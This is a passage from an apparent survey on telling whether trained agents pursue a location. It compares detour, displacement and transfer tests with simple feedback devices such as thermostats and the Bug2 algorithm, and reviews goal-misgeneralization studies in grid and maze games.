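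A third result shows why the obstacle has to be new. The agent in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) learned during training to get round an obstacle near the edge of its arena. It joined the same habitual paths from different starts, and kept doing so after the reward moved. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour after training might have mistaken this habit for a detour.

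### Does a detour show what an agent cares about?

Alexander Turner's research team proposed using detours to find out which outcomes an agent has learned to value. The experimenter places several things that accompanied reward in training so that going towards one lengthens the route to another, then varies how close each one is to the agent. The team argues that if the agent gives up some progress towards each of two things for the sake of the other, it must value both to some extent, and that it will never take a detour to get something it doesn't value at all.

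An agent can pass up a nearer object and reach a farther one without preferring the farther one. Suppose an agent starts at (1,1) in an open 7 by 7 grid, with a gem at (1,4) and a coin at (7,3). It ignores the gem, 3 moves away, and travels 8 moves to the coin. It seems to prefer the coin, but the rule "right if free, otherwise up" produces exactly the same run. If the experimenter moves the gem to (4,1), still 3 moves away, the agent runs into it on the way and now seems to prefer the gem. Removing the coin shows that the agent wasn't pursuing it, because the agent's path stays the same.

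An experimenter can't take away an old location, since there is no object there to remove. Something along the detour, such as a bright tile beside an opening, may be attracting the agent, and once it is through the opening, an ordinary movement habit could take it the rest of the way. A detour is evidence of a pursued location only if nothing along it would have drawn the agent anyway.

An experimenter can check this by adapting Tolman and Honzik's two blocks. A wall runs along column 4 of the grid, with openings at the top and bottom, and the agent starts at (1,4), so both routes to (7,4) take 12 moves. The experimenter first blocks (5,1), just beyond the bottom opening. An agent that pursues (7,4) and can plan a route should use the top opening. If the experimenter then unblocks (5,1) and blocks (5,7), that agent should switch to the bottom. An agent attracted by a tile beside one opening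 will go to that opening both times, even when it is a dead end.

Even a detour that passes this check provides little evidence of how strongly the agent pursues the location, because with no other attraction in the level, the agent gives up nothing by taking a longer route. Turner's team was right to include a competing object, since the length of detour an agent will accept shows the strength of the pursuit only when the agent could have gone to something else instead.

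It is also unsafe to infer that an agent doesn't value the target because it takes no detour. Martinet and colleagues' simulated rats planned by spreading a signal from the food back through a learned map, and they solved the blocked-path maze at its original size. In a maze four times as large, simulated rats without the part of the model that represented whole corridors showed no significant preference for the correct path. They had the same goal and planned the same way, but the food was so far away that the signal faded before it reached the junction.

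## Simple feedback rules that pass displacement and detour tests

A device with only a few parts can reach the old location from every starting square and get out of a deep pocket on the way. A policy that does both therefore doesn't necessarily have a map of the level or work out a route before it moves. Some of these devices pursue a particular end state by simple means, while others contain nothing that specifies one and arrive only because of how their surroundings are built.

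### A thermostat, a light-seeking vehicle and a bacterium

A simple thermostat has a dial, a thermometer and a switch. If the thermometer reads below the dial setting, the thermostat turns the heater on. The room warms until the reading passes the setting, and the heater goes off. This is negative feedback because the output reduces the error that caused it. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, describes the general form. A comparator computes the difference between a reference signal and a sensed value, and a gain stage turns that difference into output. Disturbances can alter the output before it affects the sensor.

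A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings a cold room to about 20 whether the room starts at 5 or 15, and does so again after someone has left a window open. It therefore has the equifinality that a displacement test checks for, although it stores only one number.

A thermostat would face a detour if the room had to get colder before it could get warmer. This happens with heat pumps in frosty weather, when ice forms on the outdoor unit and the pump has to run in reverse for a few minutes to melt it, taking heat from the house. A thermostat with only a dial, a thermometer and a switch would keep the pump set to heating.

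It is also easy to be wrong about what a thermostat controls. If someone holds a candle under the thermometer, the heater stays off and the room gets cold. The thermostat was regulating the temperature of the thermometer, which normally matches that of the room.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg designed imaginary vehicles that do something similar in space. One has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels at the back. A wire connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, which turns faster when the sensor receives more light. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns left. Once it faces the lamp, the two sensors receive equal light and it drives straight ahead.

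In an open room, this vehicle reaches the lamp from almost any starting position. It speeds up as it gets closer and runs into the lamp. If the wires are uncrossed and slow the wheels instead, the vehicle still turns towards the lamp but stops near it. Neither version has a memory, and both behave like the "direct approach" candidate described earlier. A glass wall between them and the lamp stops both.

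A device can also miss its target because its feedback is badly adjusted. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes a machine that steers by the light of a moving goal and turns too far when the goal moves. Overshooting produces a stronger signal, which turns the machine too far the other way. The swings grow, and the machine misses. An experimenter who recorded only its final position might conclude that it had no target.

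The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food with even less steering. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles, which points it in a nearly random new direction. It compares the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration has risen, it waits longer before the next tumble.

A simplified version on a line shows why this works. Suppose the bacterium tumbles after one step in ten when moving towards the food and after one step in five when moving away, and half of all tumbles reverse its direction. In the long run, two thirds of its steps go towards the food, so it gains one square every three steps on average. (Real bacteria can have a much weaker bias, as Lee and McShea found.)

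The randomness also gets the bacterium out of dead ends. In the simplified version, after a tumble turns it away from the food, it has a 73% chance of taking at least four steps in that direction before turning back. Given enough time, it can leave a pocket that would trap the light-seeking vehicle indefinitely.

### How Bug2 gets round any wall

Bug algorithms are a family of rules that reliably get robots round obstacles. In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) asked how little a robot needs to guarantee that it reaches a target on a flat surface. Their robot has its own coordinates and the target's, can store a few numbers, and detects an obstacle only by touching it. It can move straight towards the target, follow the edge of an obstacle, or stop.

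The best-known of their rules is Bug2. It uses the straight line from the start to the target:

1. Move along the line towards the target. On hitting an obstacle, remember that point, called the hit point, and turn left.
2. Follow the obstacle's edge until you are back on the line, closer to the target than the hit point was, with no wall directly ahead. Then return to step 1.
3. If you get back to the hit point without finding such a place, the target is unreachable, so stop.

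The guarantee comes from the distance condition in step 2. The robot always leaves an obstacle at a point closer to the target than the point where it hit the obstacle, and the next hit point is closer still, so it never uses the same hit point twice. The line crosses the obstacles only a finite number of times, so the robot runs out of possible hit points and reaches the target if a route exists.

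LaValle (2020), in *The Bug2 strategy*, gives the limit on the distance travelled as

*d* + ½ Σ *nᵢpᵢ*,

where *d* is the straight-line distance from start to target, *pᵢ* is the perimeter of obstacle *i*, and *nᵢ* is the number of times the line crosses its edge. For a simple round obstacle *nᵢ* is 2, so the robot walks round it at most once. The limit is much higher for a winding obstacle that crosses the line many times, and the robot may then cover some stretches of its edge repeatedly.

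### Bug2 in the 7 by 7 grid

The pocket from the previous section is a U-shaped wall, open to the left, with the target behind it at (7,4). Lumelsky and Stepanov also show their rule working on square cells, so the rule is easy to trace. The robot starts at (1,4), so the line runs along row 4.

| Moves | Path | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | (1,4) to (4,4) | Moves along the line and hits the wall at (5,4), 3 squares from the target |
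| 4–5 | (4,4) to (2,4) | Follows the inside of the pocket back out; it is still on the line, but farther away than the hit point |
| 6–7 | (2,4) to (2,6) | Goes round the tip of the upper arm |
| 8–11 | (2,6) to (6,6) | Follows the outside of the upper arm |
| 12–13 | (6,6) to (6,4) | Comes down behind the pocket and meets the line 1 square from the target |
| 14 | (6,4) to (7,4) | Leaves the wall and arrives |

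The loop round this wall is 20 moves, so the limit is 6 + 20 = 26, and Bug2's path takes 14. A planner would take 10 because it would never enter the pocket. But if the run starts inside the pocket at (4,4), both take 11 moves. An experimenter who used only that start could not tell them apart, although Bug2 has no map and compares no routes.

Asymmetrical walls distinguish Bug2 from a planner better. If a wall runs along column 4 with an opening only at the top, Bug2 gets from (1,4) to (7,4) in 12 moves, the shortest possible. If the opening is at the bottom, Bug2 still turns left at the wall and goes up, then follows the outer wall most of the way round the grid and arrives after 22 moves. A planner takes 12 moves in both cases.

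Whether Bug2 passes can depend on the time limit. One of the studies described earlier stopped each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest route. Under that limit, Bug2 passes the pocket test from (1,4) with one move to spare, but it fails with the opening at the bottom, where the limit is 18 moves.

Bug1, from the same paper, does worse under such limits. It walks fully around each obstacle, then returns by the shorter way to the point nearest the target. Bug1 also guarantees arrival, but it takes 34 moves in the pocket example. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (2018) describes an earlier comparison in a complex maze, with four starting positions, in which Bug2 and another rule took the longest paths and usually ran out of time.

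Some of this inefficiency is unavoidable for a robot that senses obstacles only by touch. Lumelsky and Stepanov prove that for any rule using this information, some scene forces a path nearly as long as the starting distance to the target plus the perimeters of nearby obstacles. In their proof, the robot starts at the closed end of a corridor that opens away from the target, and only the parts of the walls that it touches become real obstacles. This limit does not apply to the CoinRun and maze policies, because they receive an image of their surroundings.

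These policies can't be running Bug2, however, because Bug2 needs memory and they have none. In the traced run, the robot moves right from (3,4) on its way into the pocket and left from the same square on its way out. A memoryless policy can't tell the two visits apart. Bug2 is a more plausible explanation for agents with memory, such as the blind navigation agents described earlier.

### Rules that arrive without a target

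A pure wall-follower is even simpler than Bug2 because it doesn't need to know where the target is. It moves forward while keeping a wall on its right. In a maze without loops, all the walls connect, so this rule takes it along every corridor and back.

The cheese maze has no loops, so a wall-follower would reach the old corner from any start. Suppose such a maze has narrow corridors and 100 free squares, joined by 99 connections. The wall-follower crosses each connection once in each direction, so a full circuit takes 198 moves. The circuit passes through every square, so the wall-follower scores 100% if the experimenter stops each run at first contact and allows enough time. If the runs continue to a fixed time limit, it is in any particular dead end for only one move in 198, about 0.5% of the time.

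The wall-follower also gets past the blocks described earlier for the cheese maze, which create no loops. In a maze with loops, it fails if the wall it follows doesn't connect to the rest, because it circles that wall forever. Like Bug2, it needs some memory, in this case to track which way it is facing. Orseau and colleagues classed one wall-following run as the behavior of a device rather than an agent.

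The Pledge algorithm poses a harder problem for these tests because it combines wall-following with a preferred direction. If the preferred direction is to the right, the robot moves right until it hits a wall. It then follows the wall and keeps a running total of its turns, counting each left turn as minus one and each right turn as plus one. It leaves the wall when it faces right again and the total is zero.

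This rule also gets the robot out of the pocket. Starting at (4,4), the robot goes back to (2,6), leaves the wall and moves right until it hits the outer wall at (7,6). It then circles the outer wall, first reaching (7,4) on move 31. A run that ended there would look like a long but successful detour. If the run continues, the robot passes (7,4) every 24 moves and never stops.

Lumelsky and Stepanov point out that the Pledge algorithm is for escaping from a maze, while their own rules are for finding a given point. But they note that their rules can also find an unknown exit if the robot chooses a point at infinity as its target. A preferred direction is then much like an infinitely distant target. This suggests that an agent's skill in getting around obstacles is weak evidence of whether it is heading for a place or in a direction. Starting the agent beyond the supposed target does distinguish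 the two, because Bug2 turns back from there and the Pledge algorithm keeps going.

### Whether feedback amounts to purpose

Philosophers and engineers argued about such devices long before anyone trained a maze policy. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the 1943 essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow to wartime work on predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay became one of the founding texts of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

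Rosenblueth and colleagues call behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation in space or time to something else. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, but a clock isn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed towards any specific final condition.

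In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argue that all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, in the sense that signals from the goal must guide it at some point. The signals may stop before the movement ends. A torpedo corrects its course along the way, but a snake can strike at a frog too fast to correct its aim. They treat prediction separately. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be.

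Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purpose is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but they think the concept is too useful to give up. The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the problem was more serious. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he notes that they define behavior as any change relative to the surroundings, which would include a motionless object with other things moving around it. According to Drack and Pouvreau's *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy’s “General Systemology”* (2015), his main objections are that the test for whether behavior is directed towards a final condition is arbitrary, and that the definitions are so broad that they cover all behavior.

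A displacement test alone can assign goals arbitrarily. A wound-up clock eventually runs down, whatever time it shows at the start and however often someone moves its hands. Because the clock reaches this condition from many different starts, the test would count being run down as its goal.

In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remark that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper. They defended purpose as one of several valid ways to analyse a process, as Drack and Pouvreau report. They argued that the concept makes goal-directed behavior simpler to analyse and that using it doesn't imply that later events cause earlier ones.

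This is a reasonable defence of talking about purposes, but it doesn't help an experimenter choose which final condition to use. The experimenter can choose one by intervening on the system. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 23 changes the temperature at which the room settles but leaves the rest of the thermostat unchanged. The clock has no setting that would make it end up in any state other than run down.

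Another critic, the philosopher Hans Jonas, objected that cybernetics confuses having a purpose with carrying one out. A thermostat may only be carrying out the purpose of whoever set the dial. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Orseau and colleagues cite, considers the thermostat the simplest artifact we can usefully describe as having beliefs and goals. Behavioral tests don't need to settle this dispute, because an agent can pursue a location whether or not it has a purpose of its own.

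### Target, arena shape and planning

When an agent keeps arriving at the same place, three questions are easy to confuse: whether its rule includes a target, whether the arena would bring it there even without one, and whether it plans.

The thermostat, Bug2, the light-seeking vehicle and the bacterium all pursue something by simple means. A rule has a target variable if it stores or receives a value that specifies the end state, so that changing only this value changes the end state. The thermostat stores a temperature, and Bug2 stores coordinates. The light-seeking vehicle and the bacterium store no target, but they receive a signal that depends on where the lamp or the food is.

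Neither the wall-follower nor the rule "right if free, otherwise up" has a target variable, and the outer walls are what stop the second rule. To make either one stop somewhere else, an experimenter has to change the arena or rewrite the rule. The Pledge algorithm has a preferred direction that an experimenter can change, but a direction doesn't specify where to stop.

The review *Teleonomy* notes that cybernetic theorists often first defined goal-directedness by behavioral criteria, such as persistence and plasticity, and then looked for the kind of organization that produces it. The second step is necessary because a rule without a target, such as the wall-follower, can behave much like a goal-directed one in an arena of the right shape.

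Planning is separate from pursuing a location, because it concerns how the agent chooses its route. A planner compares possible routes before it moves, which Bug2 never does. The documentation for the Robotics Toolbox, a software library, describes its Bug2 program as "not a planner", although the title of Lumelsky and Stepanov's paper includes "path-planning". An agent can also plan without pursuing a fixed location, for example by working out the best route to the rightmost square it can reach, wherever that is.

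According to Drack and Pouvreau, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy made a similar division in 1950. He distinguished processes such as feedback, which built-in structures direct, from processes that reach the same final state through the interaction of their parts. He separated both from true purposiveness, in which foresight of the goal determines the behavior.

A trained policy's weights aren't labeled, so experimenters have to infer its target variable from behavior, using changed layouts and far-side starts as well as detours. To find out whether the agent plans, they can compare mirror-image detours, as with the 12 and 22 moves above, or open a shortcut that the agent could not find by touch.

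A shortcut of this kind is easy to add to the 7 by 7 grid, where the wall again runs along column 4 with an opening at the top. If the experimenter also opens (4,3), one square below where Bug2 hits the wall, the shortest route drops from 12 moves to 8. Bug2 turns left as usual, misses the gap and still takes 12. If the new gap is at (4,5) instead, Bug2 finds it immediately and takes 8.

The table shows how each device does on four more tests. The trap is a pocket between the device and its target or, for the thermostat, an iced-up heat pump.

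| Device | Trap | Shortcut out of sensor range | Changed arena shape | Moved target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fails: keeps calling for heat when the pump must first run in reverse | Fails: runs the heater when opening a window to warmer air would be quicker | Passes if the heater is strong enough for the new room | Passes: the room follows the dial |
| Light-seeking vehicle | Fails: drives into a glass pocket and stays there | Fails unless the light through the gap steers it there | Passes if its path to the lamp is clear | Passes: follows the lamp |
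| Run-and-tumble bacterium | Passes by chance, often slowly | Fails except by chance | Passes if the chemical still spreads from the food | Passes once the chemical has spread from the new place |
| Bug2 | Passes | Fails if the gap is on the side it doesn't follow | Passes if the coordinates still mark the same place | Passes if it receives the new coordinates; otherwise goes to the old ones |
| Pledge algorithm | Gets out, but doesn't stop at the target | Fails unless its path happens to meet the gap | Fails: goes wherever its direction and the walls lead | Fails: its path doesn't change |
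| Wall-follower | Gets out, but doesn't stop at the target | Fails unless its wall leads through the gap | Fails if its wall no longer leads past the target | Fails: its path doesn't change |

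## New layouts, mirrored layouts and separated objects

A transfer test puts the agent in layouts it never saw in training. Much of the published work on small agents uses such tests, because a program that generates training levels can just as easily generate test levels. The conclusions a test supports depend on what the new levels share with the training levels.

### What an ordinary new layout rules out

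A policy that does well on new layouts isn't replaying a memorized sequence of moves. In a 7 by 7 grid with the start at (1,1) and the reward at (7,7), suppose each remaining square has a 25% chance of being a wall. Any one shortest route crosses 11 of those squares, and all 11 are free in only about 4% of grids. An agent that had memorized that route would fail in the rest.

The rule "right if free, otherwise up" does better, reaching (7,7) in about 23% of these grids. A well-trained policy would reach it much more often, so results on the training levels are already evidence against this rule. It therefore makes sense to run each candidate rule on the training levels before designing any special test, because a rule that scores far below the policy there doesn't describe the policy.

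Adding more layouts of the same kind doesn't tell us much more. Langosco and colleagues note that preventing goal misgeneralization takes a different kind of variety. If the reward was up and to the right of the start in all 100,000 training levels, then success on a new level with the same arrangement is equally consistent with a movement rule, a landmark and a pursued location. A high score on new levels from the same generator therefore shows that the policy is skilled, but not which of the three explains its behavior.

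### Mirrored, rotated and swapped layouts

A stronger transfer test changes where the reward lies relative to the start. The simplest way is to reflect an existing level, rotate it a quarter turn, transpose it (exchange its rows and columns) or swap the start and the reward. All four changes preserve the number of walls and the length of the shortest route, so a difference in either can't explain a failure on the new version.

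Suppose an agent trained in an open 7 by 7 grid, starting at (1,4), with the reward at the centre, (4,4). The rule "right if free, otherwise up" would have earned the reward every time, because its path passes through the centre, where the episode ended. The table shows where three policies end up if the test runs continue after the agent reaches the reward.

| Change | New start | Movement rule | Pursues (4,4) | Pursues the reward object |
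|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect left to right | (7,4) | (7,7) | (4,4) | (4,4) |
| Rotate a quarter turn clockwise | (4,7) | (7,7) | (4,4) | (4,4) |
| Transpose | (4,1) | (7,7) | (4,4) | (4,4) |
| Swap start and reward | (4,4) | (7,7) | (4,4) | (1,4) |

The first three changes separate the movement rule from the pursued location because they move the start and leave the centre where it was. Like new starting points, these changes would not help if the reward had been in the top right corner, because the movement rule ends there from every square. Mirroring a corner level can identify only policies that follow something that moves with the level, such as the reward object or a coloured tile.

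Transposing is easy to get wrong because its effect depends on whether rows are counted from the top or the bottom. Here they are counted from the bottom, so transposing leaves the bottom left and top right corners in place. It would swap those corners if rows were counted from the top, as they usually are in image arrays.

The experimenter must also transform the level itself, not just its image. The agent described earlier got stuck when Shah and colleagues flipped only its input image. Flipping the image without changing the controls has the same effect as swapping two buttons, so it tests something else. In a properly mirrored level, pressing "left" still moves the agent to the left of the image.

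### A useful design from a language-model study

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal and colleagues) applied all four changes to 300 grids of various sizes and wall densities. The agent, a language model called GPT-OSS-20B, received each grid as text and chose one move at a time. It made ten runs on each grid, and the researchers compared every grid with its transformed version.

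The changes made no significant difference to how often the model reached the goal or how many of its moves were optimal. The smaller of the two *p*-values was 0.18, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time. This doesn't prove that the changes had no effect, but the estimated effects were small. Tests on these grids could have revealed that the model reached the goal only when the goal lay in a favoured direction, or that it depended on particular layouts, but the results showed no sign of either.

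The model did respond to an irrelevant object. In some grids a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. These results count against the explanation that only the stated goal influences the model's route.

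The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained that keys open doors. The best comparison for the 67.3% figure would be how often the model took the same route when there was no key on it.

These results are not evidence about small trained policies. The prompt told the model which square was the goal and asked it to take as few steps as possible, so nobody had to infer where it was trying to go. The model also hadn't spent millions of steps in grids with the reward always on one side, which might give a small policy a habit of moving right or an old location to return to. An experimenter can still use the design by pairing each level with a transformed copy and adding an object that looks important but does nothing.

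### Colour against shape

Another kind of transfer test separates two features that always occurred together in training. In a second version of their maze, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a random place each time. Going to a fixed location or in a fixed direction would have earned little reward, so neither can be the main explanation for the mouse's success.

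In the test mazes, the mouse could go to a yellow gem or a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, leaving out runs where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Runs where the gem was on the way to the line would inflate this figure, but a mouse with no preference would score 89% only if nearly 80% of the runs were like that, which is very unlikely with random placement. The test could have rejected either "go to yellow things" or "go to diagonal lines", and it rejected the second.

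Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this result on a much larger scale in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

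A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Yellow has high red and green values, while pure red has only a high red value. An agent that detects its goal through the green channel therefore responds to the yellow gem but can't detect the red line. An observer would see a preference for colour over shape, although the agent never compared the two.

Retraining with a different random seed could also change the preference. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, but several may not be enough to reveal the exceptions. Likewise, one agent may pursue a corner while another from the same training procedure follows a movement rule, so an experimenter should test many agents before saying what the procedure produces.

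### Keys, shields and trees

A test can also change when an object is useful. In Keys and Chests, another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent usually still collected all the keys before opening the last chests.

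The results on these levels reject the explanation that the agent collects only the keys it needs. They don't show whether it pursues a large collection of keys or simply approaches anything that looks like a key. The agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the top right corner of the screen, which favours the second explanation. An experimenter who recorded only where the agent finished might have concluded that it was pursuing the corner itself. Moving the display to another corner would have revealed the mistake.

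Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in a grid game where the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but give no points. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples.

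The long episodes could rule out the explanation that the agent collects shields only when it needs protection. Once the monsters were gone, the comparison agents, which were trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random, so those pickups were probably accidental. The agent trained on short episodes picked up shields more often than they did, but less often than an agent that always preferred shields.

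In their other grid game, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test phase. It became good at chopping, cut down nearly all the trees, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less.

To see what had changed, Shah and colleagues measured how strongly the policy moved towards trees at different stages of training and with different numbers of trees standing. Around the first peak in reward, it moved towards trees even when only one to three were left. By the end of training, it mostly ignored them unless there were at least seven. These tests could distinguish "chop whenever possible" from "chop when trees are plentiful", and which description fit the policy depended on the stage of training.

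None of these three games rewards the agent for reaching one fixed place, so they can't show whether a policy pursues a location. But they illustrate how to test whether a behaviour depends on circumstances, by changing one quantity, such as the number of trees, and checking whether the policy's actions change with it.

### How often training must separate two goals

In all the examples so far, training gave the agent little or no experience of the situations that separated the two explanations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how much of this experience would be enough. They built three grid tasks, each with a true goal and a proxy goal:

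- In the corner task, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner.
- In the dish task, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and both appear in random places.
- In the keys task, most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied the share of training levels that were distinguishing, as defined earlier, from none to all. They then tested the agents on 256 new levels, nearly all of them distinguishing. Some agents were trained with domain randomization, the standard method, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. In the corner and keys tasks, these agents pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of their training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

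A few such levels may not help. Suppose the return on every level lies between 0 and 1, and a share *α* of the training levels are distinguishing. If a policy ignores the cheese on these levels but is perfect on all the others, its average return is at most *α* below the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within *ε* of the best possible, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, training may stop at this policy. For example, when 1% of the levels are distinguishing, ignoring the cheese on them lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

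The same argument applies to locations and movement rules. If only 1% of the training levels start the agent on the far side of the reward, a policy that always moves right can lose at most 0.01 by failing on them. So a few far-side starts in training don't guarantee that the agent learned a location.

#### What the corner task can reject

Of the three tasks, only the corner task has a fixed place. It improves on the earlier corner-cheese maze by starting the mouse on a random free square. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the agents as if reaching the corner were the goal. This score was high where the cheese score was low, so the agents that missed the cheese were often reaching the corner, from many different starts and in mazes with unfamiliar walls.

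That rules out cheese-seeking and memorized routes as explanations for those agents. It doesn't rule out a habit of moving up and left with some reaction to walls, because the top left corner lies up or left of every possible start. The corner score counts only the first visit, so it doesn't show whether the mouse stayed.

To see where particular agents failed, the researchers kept the wall layout and the mouse's starting position fixed and placed the cheese on each of 122 free squares in turn. They coloured each square by the average return the agent earned with the cheese there. As the share of distinguishing levels in training grew, agents generally collected the cheese from more squares, though some still failed when it was on certain squares.

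A high return on one of these maps can be accidental, because a mouse on its way to the corner will collect any cheese in its path. A trail of high returns from the start to the corner might therefore just trace the mouse's usual route. A map of the basin of attraction would be more useful for telling a pursued location from a movement habit, because it varies the mouse's starting position while keeping the cheese in place.

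#### What the dish task adds

The dish task could separate pursuit of the cheese from pursuit of the dish. The agent's input was a set of grids of zeros and ones, called channels. In the main experiment, six identical channels marked the dish and one marked the cheese. When the researchers used one channel for each object, agents were much less likely to pursue the dish, even when few training levels distinguished the two goals. As with the yellow gem, the agent's apparent preference depended partly on how the objects appeared in its input.

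#### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that favour levels with high regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese tends to have high regret on distinguishing levels, so it practises on them more often. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods tested produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. In the keys task, one of these methods did worse than domain randomization because it estimated regret poorly.

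These methods might not find the levels needed to tell whether a mouse pursues a location or follows a movement rule. When the cheese is far from the corner, a mouse that pursues the corner and one that always heads up and left may miss the cheese equally often. They then have the same regret, even though they might have behaved differently from another starting position.

### Preferences among 24 objects

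Brown and Young (2026) compared many pairs of objects in the two-object mazes mentioned earlier. They trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes with the agent and the goal object on random free squares, so an agent couldn't succeed by always moving in one direction or going to one place. They trained one agent on each of 12 goals, which combined three colours with four shapes, then trained copies of those agents on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents in the main analysis.

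They then tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. Each agent ran 100 episodes on each of the 276 pairs, for a total of nearly 3 million episodes across the 108 agents. The agent's choice in each episode was the object it reached first.

To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. The odds multiply under this scoring, so if an agent chooses a cross over a ring four times as often as the reverse, and a ring over a plus sign four times as often, it should choose the cross over the plus sign by 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred the cross to the ring, the ring to the plus sign, and the plus sign to the cross.

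Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure comes from a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. It excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

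#### What the preferences depended on

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem seemed to show. This may be because the red, green and blue objects here each used a single colour channel, while yellow uses two. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too.

Earlier training also affected an agent's later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, but crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. This resembles what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that already has one reliable signal for food learns little about a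 second signal that accompanies it.

These results contradict the simple explanation that an agent pursues only its most recent goal. But each agent was trained with a single seed, so the overall patterns are more reliable than any one agent's preferences.

#### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their model describes each object *x* by a list of zeros and ones that marks its colour and shape. A table *M* gives the effect of training on one feature on the value of another. If all values start at zero and the agent trains fully on a goal *g*, the model gives another object the value

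V(*x*) = V(*g*) × (*x* · *Mg*) / (*g* · *Mg*).

In Brown and Young's fitted table, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25%, so the model predicts that the agent will usually choose the blue cross over the red ring. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained on one goal, but it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals, with about half the error of a model that treats every outcome as equally likely.

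### What a consistent preference order says about goals

The consistent order is a real finding, since training did not require the agents to treat unfamiliar pairs consistently. It supports saying that an agent prefers crosses to rings, much as we might say that an animal prefers one food to another.

A consistent order of preference doesn't show how the agent gets to the object. Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle would also have a consistent order if its sensors responded more strongly to some colours than to others, but it would get stuck behind a glass wall. To find out whether an agent pursues its preferred object flexibly, an experimenter would have to put that object behind an obstacle and leave a less preferred one in the open.

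A low score can also have several causes. The agent may fail to detect the object, or mistake it for part of the wall. Brown and Young assigned a score of zero to reaching neither object. Most objects scored below zero on average, so the agents typically didn't pursue them. The order of these objects may therefore be weak evidence of what the agent pursues.

Most importantly for locations, the scores rank objects, not places. Because the objects appeared in random squares, a tendency to favour one side of the maze would largely average out. For example, if an agent had a clear preference for crosses and a habit of drifting right, the scores would show only the preference for crosses.

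Two identical objects would solve this problem, because the agent could then prefer one over the other only for its location. For an agent trained from (1,4) with the reward at (4,4), the experimenter could put one copy of the reward object at (4,4) and another at (1,7), each three moves from the start. The rule "right if free, otherwise up" and pursuit of (4,4) both lead to the copy at (4,4). If the experimenter then starts the agent at (7,4) and moves the second copy to (7,7), both objects are again three moves away, but the rule leads up to (7,7) and pursuit of (4,4) leads left.

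## Moving the target: the maze policy trained on corner cheese

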